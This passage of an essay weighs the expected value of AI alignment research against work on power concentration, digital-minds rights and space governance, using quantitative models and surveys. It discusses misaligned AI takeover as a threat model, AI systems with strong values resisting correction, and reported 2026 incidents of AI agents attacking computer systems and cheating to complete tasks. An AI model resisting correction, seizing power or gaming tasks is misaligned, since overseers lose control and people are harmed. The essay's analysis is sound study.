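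The best delay also depends on other assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to about a year.

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the system they are about to launch. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. If researchers can test the system during the pause, the launch should depend on the results rather than a fixed date. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

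People would also disagree about when to launch superintelligence. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should prefer an earlier launch. A cure for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would be a reason to launch later. Bostrom estimates that if ageing caused 90% fewer deaths, waiting 50 years would lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But the table implies that someone who thinks the risk is 50%, and that a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, should wait more than nine years even if only existing people count. Haggstrom's reading fits better if the risk is low or safety work is making little progress.

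In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would still quote it to argue for acceleration. The reply was that a person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible ethics, so its implications are worth working out separately. The critic also pointed out that, besides long lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A parent can therefore refuse a 20% risk of extinction in return for centuries of extra life without misjudging life expectancy.

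These models also bear on Dai's worry that safety research can lead to earlier releases. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), even humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and selfish actors who only want to survive should accept a higher risk. Giving those actors safer methods may therefore not always lower the risk.

### The same risk on five accounts

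The table compares what each approach implies about removing a 10% risk that everyone alive dies. The last row uses Newberry's smallest estimate of the number of future people, which assumes people never leave Earth.

| Approach | Value of removing the risk | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | Too large a risk for their method | Safety projects that pass ordinary cost-benefit tests |
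| Jones, γ = 2 | 37.5% of each American's consumption for life | Heavy safety spending if the risk is several percent; only brief use of risky AI |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1 | 87.5% of consumption every year | Far more safety research |
| Bostrom, existing people only | 140 years of life per person | Fast development, then a short pause |
| Longtermism, people stay on Earth | 10 trillion lives | Any delay that lowers the risk enough |

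A 10% chance of losing everyone alive today is an expected loss of 800 million lives. Counting future people makes that loss more than 12,000 times larger, even for the smallest future considered. Leaving out the far future therefore removes nearly all of the value longtermists assign to alignment, but the rest still justifies spending far more on the problem than governments do.

Whether far-future people count matters more to the choice between research and delay. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. About 22% of the people alive today would die during the pause, so the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch would fall from 80% to 70%. The pause would therefore be a mistake on Bostrom's undiscounted model. A longtermist would favor it, because a ten-point increase in humanity's chance of survival outweighs a ten-year delay. Alignment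 research that achieved the same cut without any delay would be highly valuable on both views.

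## Is alignment worth more than other ways of making advanced AI go well?

Money and people that go into alignment could instead go into preventing coups, slowing AI development, working out what rights digital minds should have, or planning how to divide up other star systems. Most of this work mainly aims to raise A, the value of the future if people keep control, and would do little to prevent a misaligned takeover. MacAskill and Trammell make the most explicit case that such work deserves about as much priority as preventing takeover and extinction.

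### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell set out their model in Forethought's supplement to the *Better Futures* essays. They define Surviving, or S, as the probability that no event before 2100 all but guarantees a future worth close to nothing. Futures in which such an event happens add almost nothing to the expected value of the future, so that value is S multiplied by the expected value if no such event happens.

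Civilisation might still collapse a few centuries later, and a future that ended so soon would be worth very little compared with one that lasted a billion years. Let Q be the chance of avoiding this, and let Flourishing, or F, be the expected value of a future that gets through both periods. The future's expected value is then about S × Q × F. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing people do now changes Q. It therefore scales the value of every option equally, and they can drop it without changing which option is best. That leaves

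S × F.

If misaligned takeover were the only threat this century and the future after a takeover were worth nothing (U = 0), S would be 1 − p and F would be roughly A. Removing the threat would then add (1 − S)F, or roughly pA, which equals p(A − U) when U = 0.

### Room for improvement

In MacAskill's usual illustration, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* calculates that eliminating the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, while raising F to 1 would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

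MacAskill and Trammell compare the two problems by raising S or F by one percentage point, and by cutting the shortfall in each (1 − S or 1 − F) by 1%. They prefer the second comparison. The table shows both comparisons, recalculated for the three pairs of values in their supplement and for the illustration above.

| S | F | Ratio for a one-point rise (F to S) | Gain from cutting 1 − S by 1% | Gain from cutting 1 − F by 1% | Ratio |
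|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

Both gains in the last row of the supplement are 100 times too large, but the ratio of 9,801 is correct. MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher ratios and settle on a ratio of about 100.

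Cutting 1 − F by 1% becomes a much more ambitious goal as F falls. In the last row, cutting 1 − S by 1% lowers a 1% risk to 0.99%, while cutting 1 − F by 1% raises F from 0.01 to 0.0199, so civilisation would have to achieve almost twice as much. The ratio of 9,801 is calculated as if these steps were the same size. If the second step is thousands of times harder, most of the apparent advantage disappears when we compare progress per unit of effort.

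### Which worlds get saved

The table assumes that rescued futures are as good as other futures. MacAskill and Trammell doubt this and give an example of how much it could matter. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it faces a 2% risk of catastrophe and its future is worth 0.19. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and its future is worth 0.01. The average risk is then 20%, and the average future is worth 0.10.

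Now suppose people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they live in a badly run world is

(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.95.

The future they have saved is worth 0.019 on average (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19). Removing all the risk therefore adds only 0.0038 to the future's expected value instead of 0.02. The gain from perfecting the future hardly changes, so it is now about 185 times as large as the gain from removing the risk.

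In this example, the risk is closely tied to how well people run the world. But much of the uncertainty about a misaligned takeover is about how hard alignment is, and the difficulty of alignment is weak evidence about whether people would use the galaxies well. If the risk were 20% in both kinds of world, the saved future would be worth the full 0.10.

The correlation could also run the other way. MacAskill and Trammell point out that nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of computing power can produce. If it can produce a great deal, AI will probably become dangerous sooner, but the future could also contain more value. Worlds at greater risk from AI would then have more value to protect. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is weaker than the first but say this is debatable.

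### Neglectedness and tractability

The value of extra work also depends on how many people already do it and how much they can achieve. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving, counting both money and skilled labour. People don't want to die, so they will probably demand more protection as the dangers of AI become obvious, but few would pay anything to ensure that resources outside the Solar System are put to their best use. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* estimates that around ten people work specifically on reaching a near-best future, though other people's work often helps as a side effect.

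The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on these priorities in March 2025. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), one participant objected that nearly every political movement, from environmentalists to libertarians, tries to steer humanity in a better direction. Another replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are thinking about how to manage a world where AI that can do most human work is common.

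MacAskill and Trammell also guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, and they regard this as the weakest part of their case. A company or foundation can fund alignment research on its own, but settling the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems requires agreement among many parties. Some people will also oppose the changes. Companies that own AI systems, for instance, would lose money if those systems had rights. The lack of public demand that makes Flourishing neglected also makes it harder to win support.

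They give several reasons for hope. Early work on AI takeover also looked intractable, including to them, but researchers and new organisations turned it into a field with many useful jobs. People can also start with small versions of the larger problems. For example, rules for mining asteroids will come up soon and could set precedents for other star systems.

Their three guesses are that Flourishing has 100 times the scale of Surviving, is 10 to 100 times as neglected and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplying these implies that extra work on Flourishing does 10 to 1,000 times as much good. With their full range for scale, the multiple ranges from 0.2 to 98,000. Yet they conclude only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as Surviving. They evidently don't trust the multiplication enough to recommend that most people working on AI takeover switch to Flourishing.

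They do argue that tractability varies less than people expect. Suppose doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, to get that far, so problems this hard should be unusual among those where any progress is possible. But a problem 100 times less tractable, at the bottom of their own range for Flourishing, would need 100 doublings, which is more effort than anyone could supply. Work on such a problem could still be worthwhile for a while, because the first few doublings in a tiny field add few people. For example, three doublings take a field from ten people to 80.

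### What the critics say

Several participants in Tremlett's debate accepted the argument about scale but rejected the conclusion. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but "much less tractable". Forum user Davidmanheim (2025) likewise argued in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that long-term trajectories are too complex, and the evidence too thin, to identify reliable ways of improving them.

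The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a related worry in the online symposium that accompanied the debate: extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of changing values or institutions tend to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought much about it.

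The worry that effects will not last counts against most work on Flourishing but not against alignment, because an AI that took over could probably keep power for a very long time. Alignment therefore has a larger advantage in durability over campaigns to change public attitudes than over preventing a permanent dictatorship.

Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, was also uneasy about shaping the future beyond ensuring that it exists. He wrote that visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today, and that ours may seem as bad to later generations. Maxime Riché suggested avoiding this problem by giving advanced AI the goal of working out which goals to pursue. Tremlett doubted that people could reliably instil any particular goal, because they don't understand present models well enough. That is a reason to work on alignment first, since Riché's proposal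 also requires a way to give AI the goals its developers intend.

Another objection is that AI safety took many years to become a productive field, and superintelligence might arrive before newer fields can do the same. MacAskill and Trammell accept that their case is stronger if AGI is at least three years away. Early work on some problems, such as how to govern other star systems, might also be redundant, because those problems will arise late enough for AI systems to do most of the work on them. MacAskill and Trammell think early work can still be very valuable even after reducing its value by 90% to account for this.

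*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence would come too late to help with some other problems, and that some solutions are possible only before it arrives. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win the AI race, but the winner would have less reason to agree afterwards. If AGI is close, that is a reason to work quickly on such agreements and postpone questions that can wait.

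### Where does a misaligned takeover fit?

Some misaligned takeovers count as survival, so comparing S and F doesn't settle whether alignment is worth more than the alternatives. MacAskill and Trammell treat a future as near zero only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Greenblatt guessed that a misaligned AI's future might be worth one ninth, which is more than 100 times that limit. Preventing such a takeover would therefore count as work on Flourishing.

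Suppose the chance of takeover is 20%, A is 0.1, and U is one sixth of A, or 0.017. If there are no other threats, S is 1, because even a takeover leaves a future worth more than 0.001. F is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.017, or 0.083. Work on Surviving then adds nothing, while solving alignment raises F by 0.017. If U were zero instead, S would be 0.8, and solving alignment would count entirely as work on Surviving and add 0.02. Solving alignment is worth about the same in both cases, but its value comes from raising F in the first and S in the second.

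MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge this problem in Forethought's footnotes. They considered separating futures that humans control from those they don't, but found the boundary blurry. They also think some people should work on improving futures in which humans have lost control, and a model that scored all such futures as zero would leave out that work.

The same ambiguity makes the 2025 debate hard to interpret. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) asked forum users how strongly they agreed that extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction than by improving futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore counted nearly all work on AI risk as improving the future and voted against prioritising extinction. William Kiely thought the footnote completely changed the statement's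 meaning, so he ignored it and voted the other way.

Two people who both wanted more alignment research could therefore vote on opposite sides. Tremlett suggested counting a takeover as extinction if the AI wasn't conscious or morally valuable. Cotton-Barratt replied that people who disagreed about what is valuable would then disagree about what counts as extinction. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva questioned the point of the exercise, because few projects predictably help with one goal and not the other.

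### Comparing by p, A and U

Sorting projects by their effects on p, A and U avoids this problem. The future's expected value is (1 − p)A + pU. Lowering p by 0.01 therefore adds 0.01 × (A − U), raising A by 0.01 adds 0.01 × (1 − p), and raising U by 0.01 adds 0.01 × p.

| Inputs | p falls by 0.01 | A rises by 0.01 | U rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, A = 0.1, U = 0 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
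| p = 0.2, A = 2/3, U = 1/9 | 0.0056 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| p = 0.5, A = 2/3, U = 1/9 | 0.0056 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The first row uses MacAskill's illustration, in which raising U by a point is worth more than lowering the chance of takeover by a point. On Greenblatt's figures for A and U, lowering the chance of takeover is worth nearly three times as much as raising U when p is 0.2. Perfecting the human future would also gain only 2.4 times as much as solving alignment (0.267 compared with 0.111), down from 36 times on MacAskill's figures.

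The next table shows what each kind of work would mainly change. The last column comes from a February 2026 survey by MacAskill, in which 16 people ranked nine causes by where they would send a highly capable person. He reported the results in the discussion of Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) and warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased.

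| Work | Chance of takeover (p) | Future if people keep control (A) | Future after a takeover (U) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Lower | May fall if dictators can use it | Little change | 2 |
| Preventing power seizures | Little change | Higher | Little change | 1 |
| Governance and slowing down | Lower if people use the time well | Higher or lower | Little change | Joint 3 |
| AI character | Lower or higher | Higher | Higher | 6 |
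| Rights of digital minds | Lower or higher | Higher if the decisions are good | Little change | 7 |
| Space governance | Little change | Higher | Little change | 9 |

AI's effect on people's reasoning and decisions tied for third. Engineered pandemics came fifth, and trade with distant civilisations came eighth. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much any of the alternatives would raise A or U per dollar, so comparisons have to rely on examples.

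### Preventing power seizures

A few people could use obedient AI to seize power, and Davidson thinks this might be worse than an AI takeover. Forethought suggests that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let more than one branch oversee it. Other democracies could also make more of the world's advanced chips, so that no country controlled superintelligence alone.

Preventing human takeovers and solving alignment increase each other's value. In the earlier example, p is 0.2, U is 0.1, a future with shared power is worth 0.5 and a human dictatorship is worth nothing. Without a solution to alignment, a human takeover happens in 10% of the worlds that avoid an AI takeover. Solving alignment alone adds only 0.02 to the expected value of the future because it makes human takeovers more common. Preventing human takeovers alone adds 0.04. Doing both adds 0.12, twice the sum of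 the separate gains, because the worlds that alignment saves from an AI takeover no longer become human dictatorships.

An extra dollar may also do more good if spent on preventing human takeover rather than AI takeover. MacAskill estimated in the discussion of Hutchinson's post that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of human power. If doubling either effort cuts its risk by a tenth, then in the same example doubling the work on AI takeover adds 0.007 and doubling the work on human takeover adds 0.004. Doubling the work on human takeover costs only a tenth to a hundredth as much, so each dollar achieves about 6 to 57 times as much. This assumes that the two problems are equally tractable and that nobody outside those communities is already doing the same work.

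Moorhouse and MacAskill's model treats the future's value as a product of several factors, which, oddly, gives a reason to favour concentrated power. A single ruler might get every factor right or every factor wrong, while many separate decision-makers would probably get some right and others wrong. In the five-factor version, the expected product is about five times as high if the factors' scores always match as it is if they are independent.

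MacAskill doesn't conclude that people should look for a good dictator. People who gain power often don't use it as nobly as they intended, and he thinks the best routes to a great future involve people with different moral views persuading and trading with one another. The model's result also depends on choosing the ruler at random from people who are as likely to score well as badly, and people who seize power would probably score worse.

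### Governance and slowing down

Slowing AI development gives researchers more time to lower p and institutions more time to raise A. Forethought suggests that a country with a secure lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken. It could keep people involved in important decisions and avoid pooling its AI companies' computing power, since pooling would roughly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. Rivals might also agree to share the benefits. Because advanced AI could make the total enormous, a guaranteed 80% share is worth more to most countries than an 80% chance of everything and a 20% chance of nothing.

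A plan that gives one country or project a large lead might also make dictatorship more likely. Suppose such a plan lowers the chance of a misaligned takeover from 20% to 15%. On either MacAskill's or Greenblatt's figures for A and U, a 5–6% reduction in A would cancel the benefit. If a dictatorship is worth nothing, A would fall by that much if about one in 18 of the futures without a misaligned takeover became dictatorships.

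Governments can limit this danger by making agreements temporary. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade other countries to join a project led by the United States. A similar approach could keep an early deal on AI from permanently settling who holds power.

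Better ways to make decisions could raise A across many issues at once. MacAskill suggests building AI advisers for officials, fact-checking systems for voters, and independent ratings of how well AI models help users form accurate beliefs. He expects people to rely on such advice too little rather than too much. But if AI takes over because people trust it too readily, the same tools could raise p.

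### The character of AI systems

An AI with good values could improve the future whether or not people keep control. If they do, it could advise them well and object when they were about to do something wrong. If it took power, it might let humanity flourish on Earth and create something valuable elsewhere. This is one reason Forethought gives more weight to value-alignment (making AI want to do good), as distinct from corrigibility (making AI accept correction from people).

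These aims can conflict. An AI with strong moral views may resist changes it considers wrong, which would raise p, the chance of takeover. Suppose work on AI character raises A by 0.01 and U by 0.05, and that p starts at 20%. With MacAskill's figures for A and U, the work would improve the long-run future as long as it didn't push p above 50%. With Greenblatt's figures, the limit is 23.5%. Someone who expects people to waste most of the future can therefore justify a much higher risk of takeover in exchange for better AI values.

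Even if MacAskill's figures are right, that limit leaves out the people alive today, many of whom could die in a takeover. It also depends on developers being able to improve an AI's values before they know how to make it reliably do what they intend. Training that fails to produce the intended behaviour might also fail to produce the intended moral character.

### Digital minds and space

Work on the rights of digital minds mainly affects A. It can also raise or lower p, since rights could make AI systems less inclined to rebel but better able to gain power. MacAskill argues that even preliminary discussion could matter, because very few people have considered which economic and political rights AI systems should have. Public interest will probably grow as AI systems become more like people, and those who have already thought about the question could then have a lot of influence.

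How much better treatment of digital minds would raise A depends on what else goes wrong. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20% and five factors multiply to give an A of 0.1. If poor treatment of digital minds is the only problem, fixing it raises A to 1 and adds 0.72 to the future's expected value. If all five factors are equally poor, each scores about 0.63, and fixing one raises A only to 0.16. That adds about 0.047, which is still more than twice the 0.02 from solving alignment, but this gain requires perfectly solving a question on which philosophers disagree.

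Space governance also affects A. At present, the first country or company to reach other star systems might keep them. MacAskill suggests that new laws and treaties could require international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System. Few people currently care about such clauses, so a small group of lawyers might be able to add one without much opposition. Settlement may begin only a few years after governments start to take it seriously.

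The case for working on space governance now depends on early rules lasting until they are needed. A superpower with a decisive technological lead could ignore a treaty clause written decades earlier. Space governance ranked last in MacAskill's survey, even though the galaxies account for almost all of the value at stake in longtermist estimates.

### What AI safety leaders want to fund

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Respondents also said whether people working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to several problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

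Work on human takeover using AI averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Work on better futures averaged +0.51. Work on misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, mainly because of respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more resources. When respondents chose up to three sub-fields most in need of significantly more resources, only 15% included technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

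The respondents were asked how the current division of resources should change, and alignment already gets much more than the alternatives, so their answers don't show that they consider human takeover more dangerous. The score for misaligned takeover is also close to zero. If the answers had a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error would be 0.13, so −0.14 could easily be chance, unlike +0.78.

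One critic pointed out that respondents could read the question in two ways. Some may have imagined dividing a fixed budget, while others may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything. The first group would lower the score of whichever problem already received the most, even if they thought it was the most important.

The same critic estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Well-known members of the community had also written widely read memos for the summit, some of which argued for giving human takeover more attention. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably formed their views or completed the survey before reading the memos.

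Another critic worried less about who was invited than about averaging so many people's answers, because each school of thought has only a few leading thinkers. This critic also listed several groups whose views differ from those of the community most associated with the summit, including MIRI, the campaign to pause AI, and academic machine learning researchers. MIRI staff gave much higher estimates of the risk from misaligned AI in Bensinger's 2021 survey, so including more people who share their views would probably have raised the score for misaligned takeover. The survey is reasonable evidence that one influential community wants to spend more on preventing human takeover, but weak evidence that this community, let alone the whole field, wants to spend less on alignment.

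### Why priorities shifted

Hutchinson noticed the same change among longtermists. A decade earlier, she wrote in May 2026, they had mostly wanted to prevent human extinction, but many had since turned to problems such as extreme concentrations of power. She identified three developments that might justify this:

- *Alignment looked more promising.* AI systems turned out to understand vague human requests quite well, and more people were working on the problem.
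- *AI was improving steadily and fairly fast.* That gives ambitious people time to plan how to seize control of it, but may not give governments time to stop them.
- *American government had deteriorated.* The federal government was less respectful of the separation of powers and more opposed to AI safety laws than she would have expected.

The first development looks less reassuring now that tests and investigations in July 2026 and the following months have found AI agents attacking real computer systems and the people who maintained them. An AI can understand a request without caring about the limits that came with it. Still, Hutchinson had already noted that when models' goals diverge from people's, the goals are often easy to understand, such as completing a task by cheating. The incidents fit that description better than the older idea of an AI with completely alien aims.

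She also suspected that some of the shift had causes that didn't justify it. The fight over control of OpenAI's board made AI companies' pursuit of power more vivid. American politics had become more divided, which made protecting democracy feel more urgent. A growing coalition of people concerned about AI found concentrated power a more plausible danger than extinction, which gave longtermists a reason to emphasise it. She worried that she was partly following the general mood herself.

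Hutchinson mainly doubted whether anything short of extinction would have predictable effects over millions of years. Immortal rulers might make a dictatorship permanent, but new technology has often overturned the balance of power, and AI would produce new technology unusually fast. She was inclined to give non-extinction risks somewhat more priority than before, but was still unsure how to compare them with extinction.

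MacAskill replied that AI safety was never mainly about preventing extinction in the sense that matters to longtermists. If AI disempowers humanity, he expects the human species to survive in most cases and AI to settle the stars in essentially all of them. He puts the chance below 1% that an event before 2100 will permanently prevent Earth-originating life from spreading to the stars. He puts the chance above 50% that an event will meaningfully change the long-run value of the civilisation that spreads, but gives a lower chance to an event whose effects people could predict.

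On this view, whether to prioritize preventing an AI takeover or a human one depends on who would use the future better, how likely each takeover is, and how much an extra year of work would reduce each risk. The possibility that an AI takeover might kill everyone matters a great deal for people alive today, but it isn't enough on its own to make preventing one the priority.

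## How far can these numbers be trusted?

The formula p(A − U) gives a precise answer even when its inputs are bad. One way to test the answer is to see how much it changes when an input changes. The table starts from Christiano's 22% chance of takeover and Greenblatt's values of two thirds for human control and one ninth for AI control, then changes one input at a time. Hardly anyone has estimated these exact quantities, so the last column gives the assumption needed to use each figure in the formula.

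| Input changed | New value | Gain, p(A − U) | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.122 | Christiano's forecast, which allows for safety work, stands in for p. The future Greenblatt would choose stands in for the best feasible one. |
| p, superforecasters | 0.0076 | 0.004 | They forecast extinction by 2100, at 0.38%. Half of takeovers cause extinction. |
| p, Clarke and colleagues' survey | 0.05 | 0.028 | Two medians multiply to give a median. |
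| p, Christiano with no safety effort | 0.5 | 0.278 | Takeover by AI that other AI systems build adds nothing. |
| p, MIRI staff | 0.8 | 0.444 | "Drastically less value" means takeover. |
| A, MacAskill's upper figure | 0.1 | 0.018 | U stays at a sixth of A, and no other catastrophe happens. |
| A, MacAskill's lower figure | 0.05 | 0.009 | The same |
| U, Soares | 0 | 0.147 | A "wasteland" is worth exactly nothing. |
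| U, Christiano in 2018 | 1/6 | 0.110 | His 25% recovery applies to Greenblatt's A. |
| U, Dai | −1/9 | 0.171 | Dai gave only the sign, so the size is invented. |
| U, Barnett | 2/3 | 0 | "About as high as A" means equal to A. |

The chance of takeover affects the answer most and can change it by a factor of about 100. A can change it by a factor of 13, and U by a factor of less than two unless Barnett is right. Excluding Barnett, the answer ranges from 0.0003 with the least favourable combination of these inputs to 0.62 with the most favourable, a factor of about 2,000.

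The range for A may be narrower only because fewer people have tried to estimate it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's ten-factor product model puts A at 0.01. That would lower the gain to 0.002 and make A almost as important as p.

Published figures for one more year of research vary even more, from 0.0005 to 2.5 microdooms, a factor of 5,000. Much of that spread comes from guesses about what the field achieves. Some inputs are also mistaken, such as the 0.75% risk in the student's calculator, which should have been 25%.

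### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Nobody can really change one input at a time, because people who lower their estimate of A usually lower U as well. When inputs depend on each other, multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer. If G stands for A − U, then

average of pG = (average p × average G) + covariance of p and G.

The covariance is positive if p and G tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For the person unsure whether AI would have alien aims or absorb human morality, the covariance is 0.03, which raises the expected gain from 0.08 to 0.11. In MacAskill and Trammell's example, badly run worlds need saving more often and have less worth saving, so the covariance is negative and lowers the expected gain.

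A second error comes from confusing a best guess with an average. Suppose someone's best guess is that a project will lower the chance of takeover by 1 in a million, but they consider reductions of 1 in 100 million, 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 equally likely. The average is about 1 in 45,000, which is 22 times the best guess, and 90% of it comes from the most optimistic case. If a calculation multiplies two independent factors that are each this uncertain, the average is nearly 500 times the product of the best guesses, and 81% of it comes from the one combination in 25 where both factors take their most optimistic values.

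Expected value is an average, so the higher figure is the right one if the five cases are equally likely. But that figure depends almost entirely on whether the most optimistic case has a probability of 20% or 2%, and people have little evidence about that.

Choosing the project with the highest estimated value adds a bias known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten projects would each do 10 units of good, and an analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low, independently of the others. The estimates are correct on average, but the chance that at least one is too high is 1,023 in 1,024. An analyst who picks the project with the highest estimate will therefore almost always expect 15 units and get 10.

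The remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. Suppose projects usually differ from the typical one by a factor of ten, while estimates are usually wrong by a factor of e. If both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a project that seems 1,000 times as good as the typical one is probably about 1,000ʷ times as good, where

w = 1 / [1 + (log₁₀ e)²].

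Raising e from 10 to 100 lowers w from a half to a fifth, and the corrected figure from about 32 to about 4. Estimates for long-run causes are much less reliable than estimates for malaria nets, so they need the larger correction. Few published estimates of alignment's value include any such correction.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Even a correct average may be a poor guide if it comes from a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. In a "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that it outweighs any doubt about his honesty. Critics sometimes compare AI safety to this mugging, and defenders often answer that the probability of catastrophe is high.

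In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, an April 2026 LessWrong post, Elliott Thornley argues that both are wrong. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to rig the coin for heaven in exchange for your wallet. Thornley says you should refuse even though the chance of hell is 50%, because the stranger is almost certainly lying. In his view, whether to act depends on the probability that your action changes the outcome. He thinks this probability is high enough to justify working on AI safety, partly because most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

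One commenter said that people usually give the defenders' answer in arguments about what governments should do. Thornley agreed that the answer works there, since a government could plausibly avert a likely catastrophe. Another commenter pointed out that if 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point, and it would be odd for them all to hold back out of worry about small probabilities.

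*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that people routinely insure against risks of one in a million. The probability for a career in alignment is above that threshold on Christiano's figure of 1 in 20,000, and also on 1 in 130,000, the figure with diminishing returns, but not on the student's uncorrected 1 in 26 million. The probability for a single dollar, 1 in 36 billion, is far below the threshold, but a donation of $36,000 reaches it. Whether the donor is acting on a negligible probability therefore depends on whether the gift counts as one act or 36,000, which seems a poor basis for deciding whether to give.

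### The devil's tickets

Philosophers disagree about whether a large enough prize can always make up for a small chance of getting it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

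Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of these features:

- *Recklessness:* for any sure benefit and any probability, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- *Timidity:* at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity:* X can be better than Y and Y better than Z without X being better than Z.

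Expected value theory has consequences that Beckstead and Thomas find unattractive, whether or not value has an upper limit. Without a limit, the theory is reckless and prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite one. With a limit, it is timid, and today's best choice can depend on events in remote places and times that nobody can affect. For example, the case for preventing a takeover could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, because their lives would have used up part of the limit on the universe's total value.

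Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts recklessness, which it calls "fanaticism". His test case is whether to spend $2,000 on saving one life for certain or on research that has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong, but thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments is that multiplying every prize by the same amount shouldn't change which gamble is better. If a 90% chance of saving two lives is better than saving one for certain, then a 90% chance of saving two million should be better than saving one million for certain. A theory with an upper limit on value can violate this principle, because it can prefer the gamble when the numbers are small and the certainty when both prizes are near the limit.

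Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. Bradley Monton defends this because each of us lives only once, so we can't count on long shots averaging out. Wilkinson answers that this is more convincing for decisions about one's own life than for moral ones, because how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many people, and long shots do average out across all of them. He also distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

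Tarsney likewise concludes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that the intuitions against long shots can't be defended in full generality. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the devil's tickets in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He argues that decision theory stops working when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational.

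Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle uncertainty about theories of value by maximising expected utility, any confidence at all in a reckless theory makes them reckless, because the stakes are highest under that theory.

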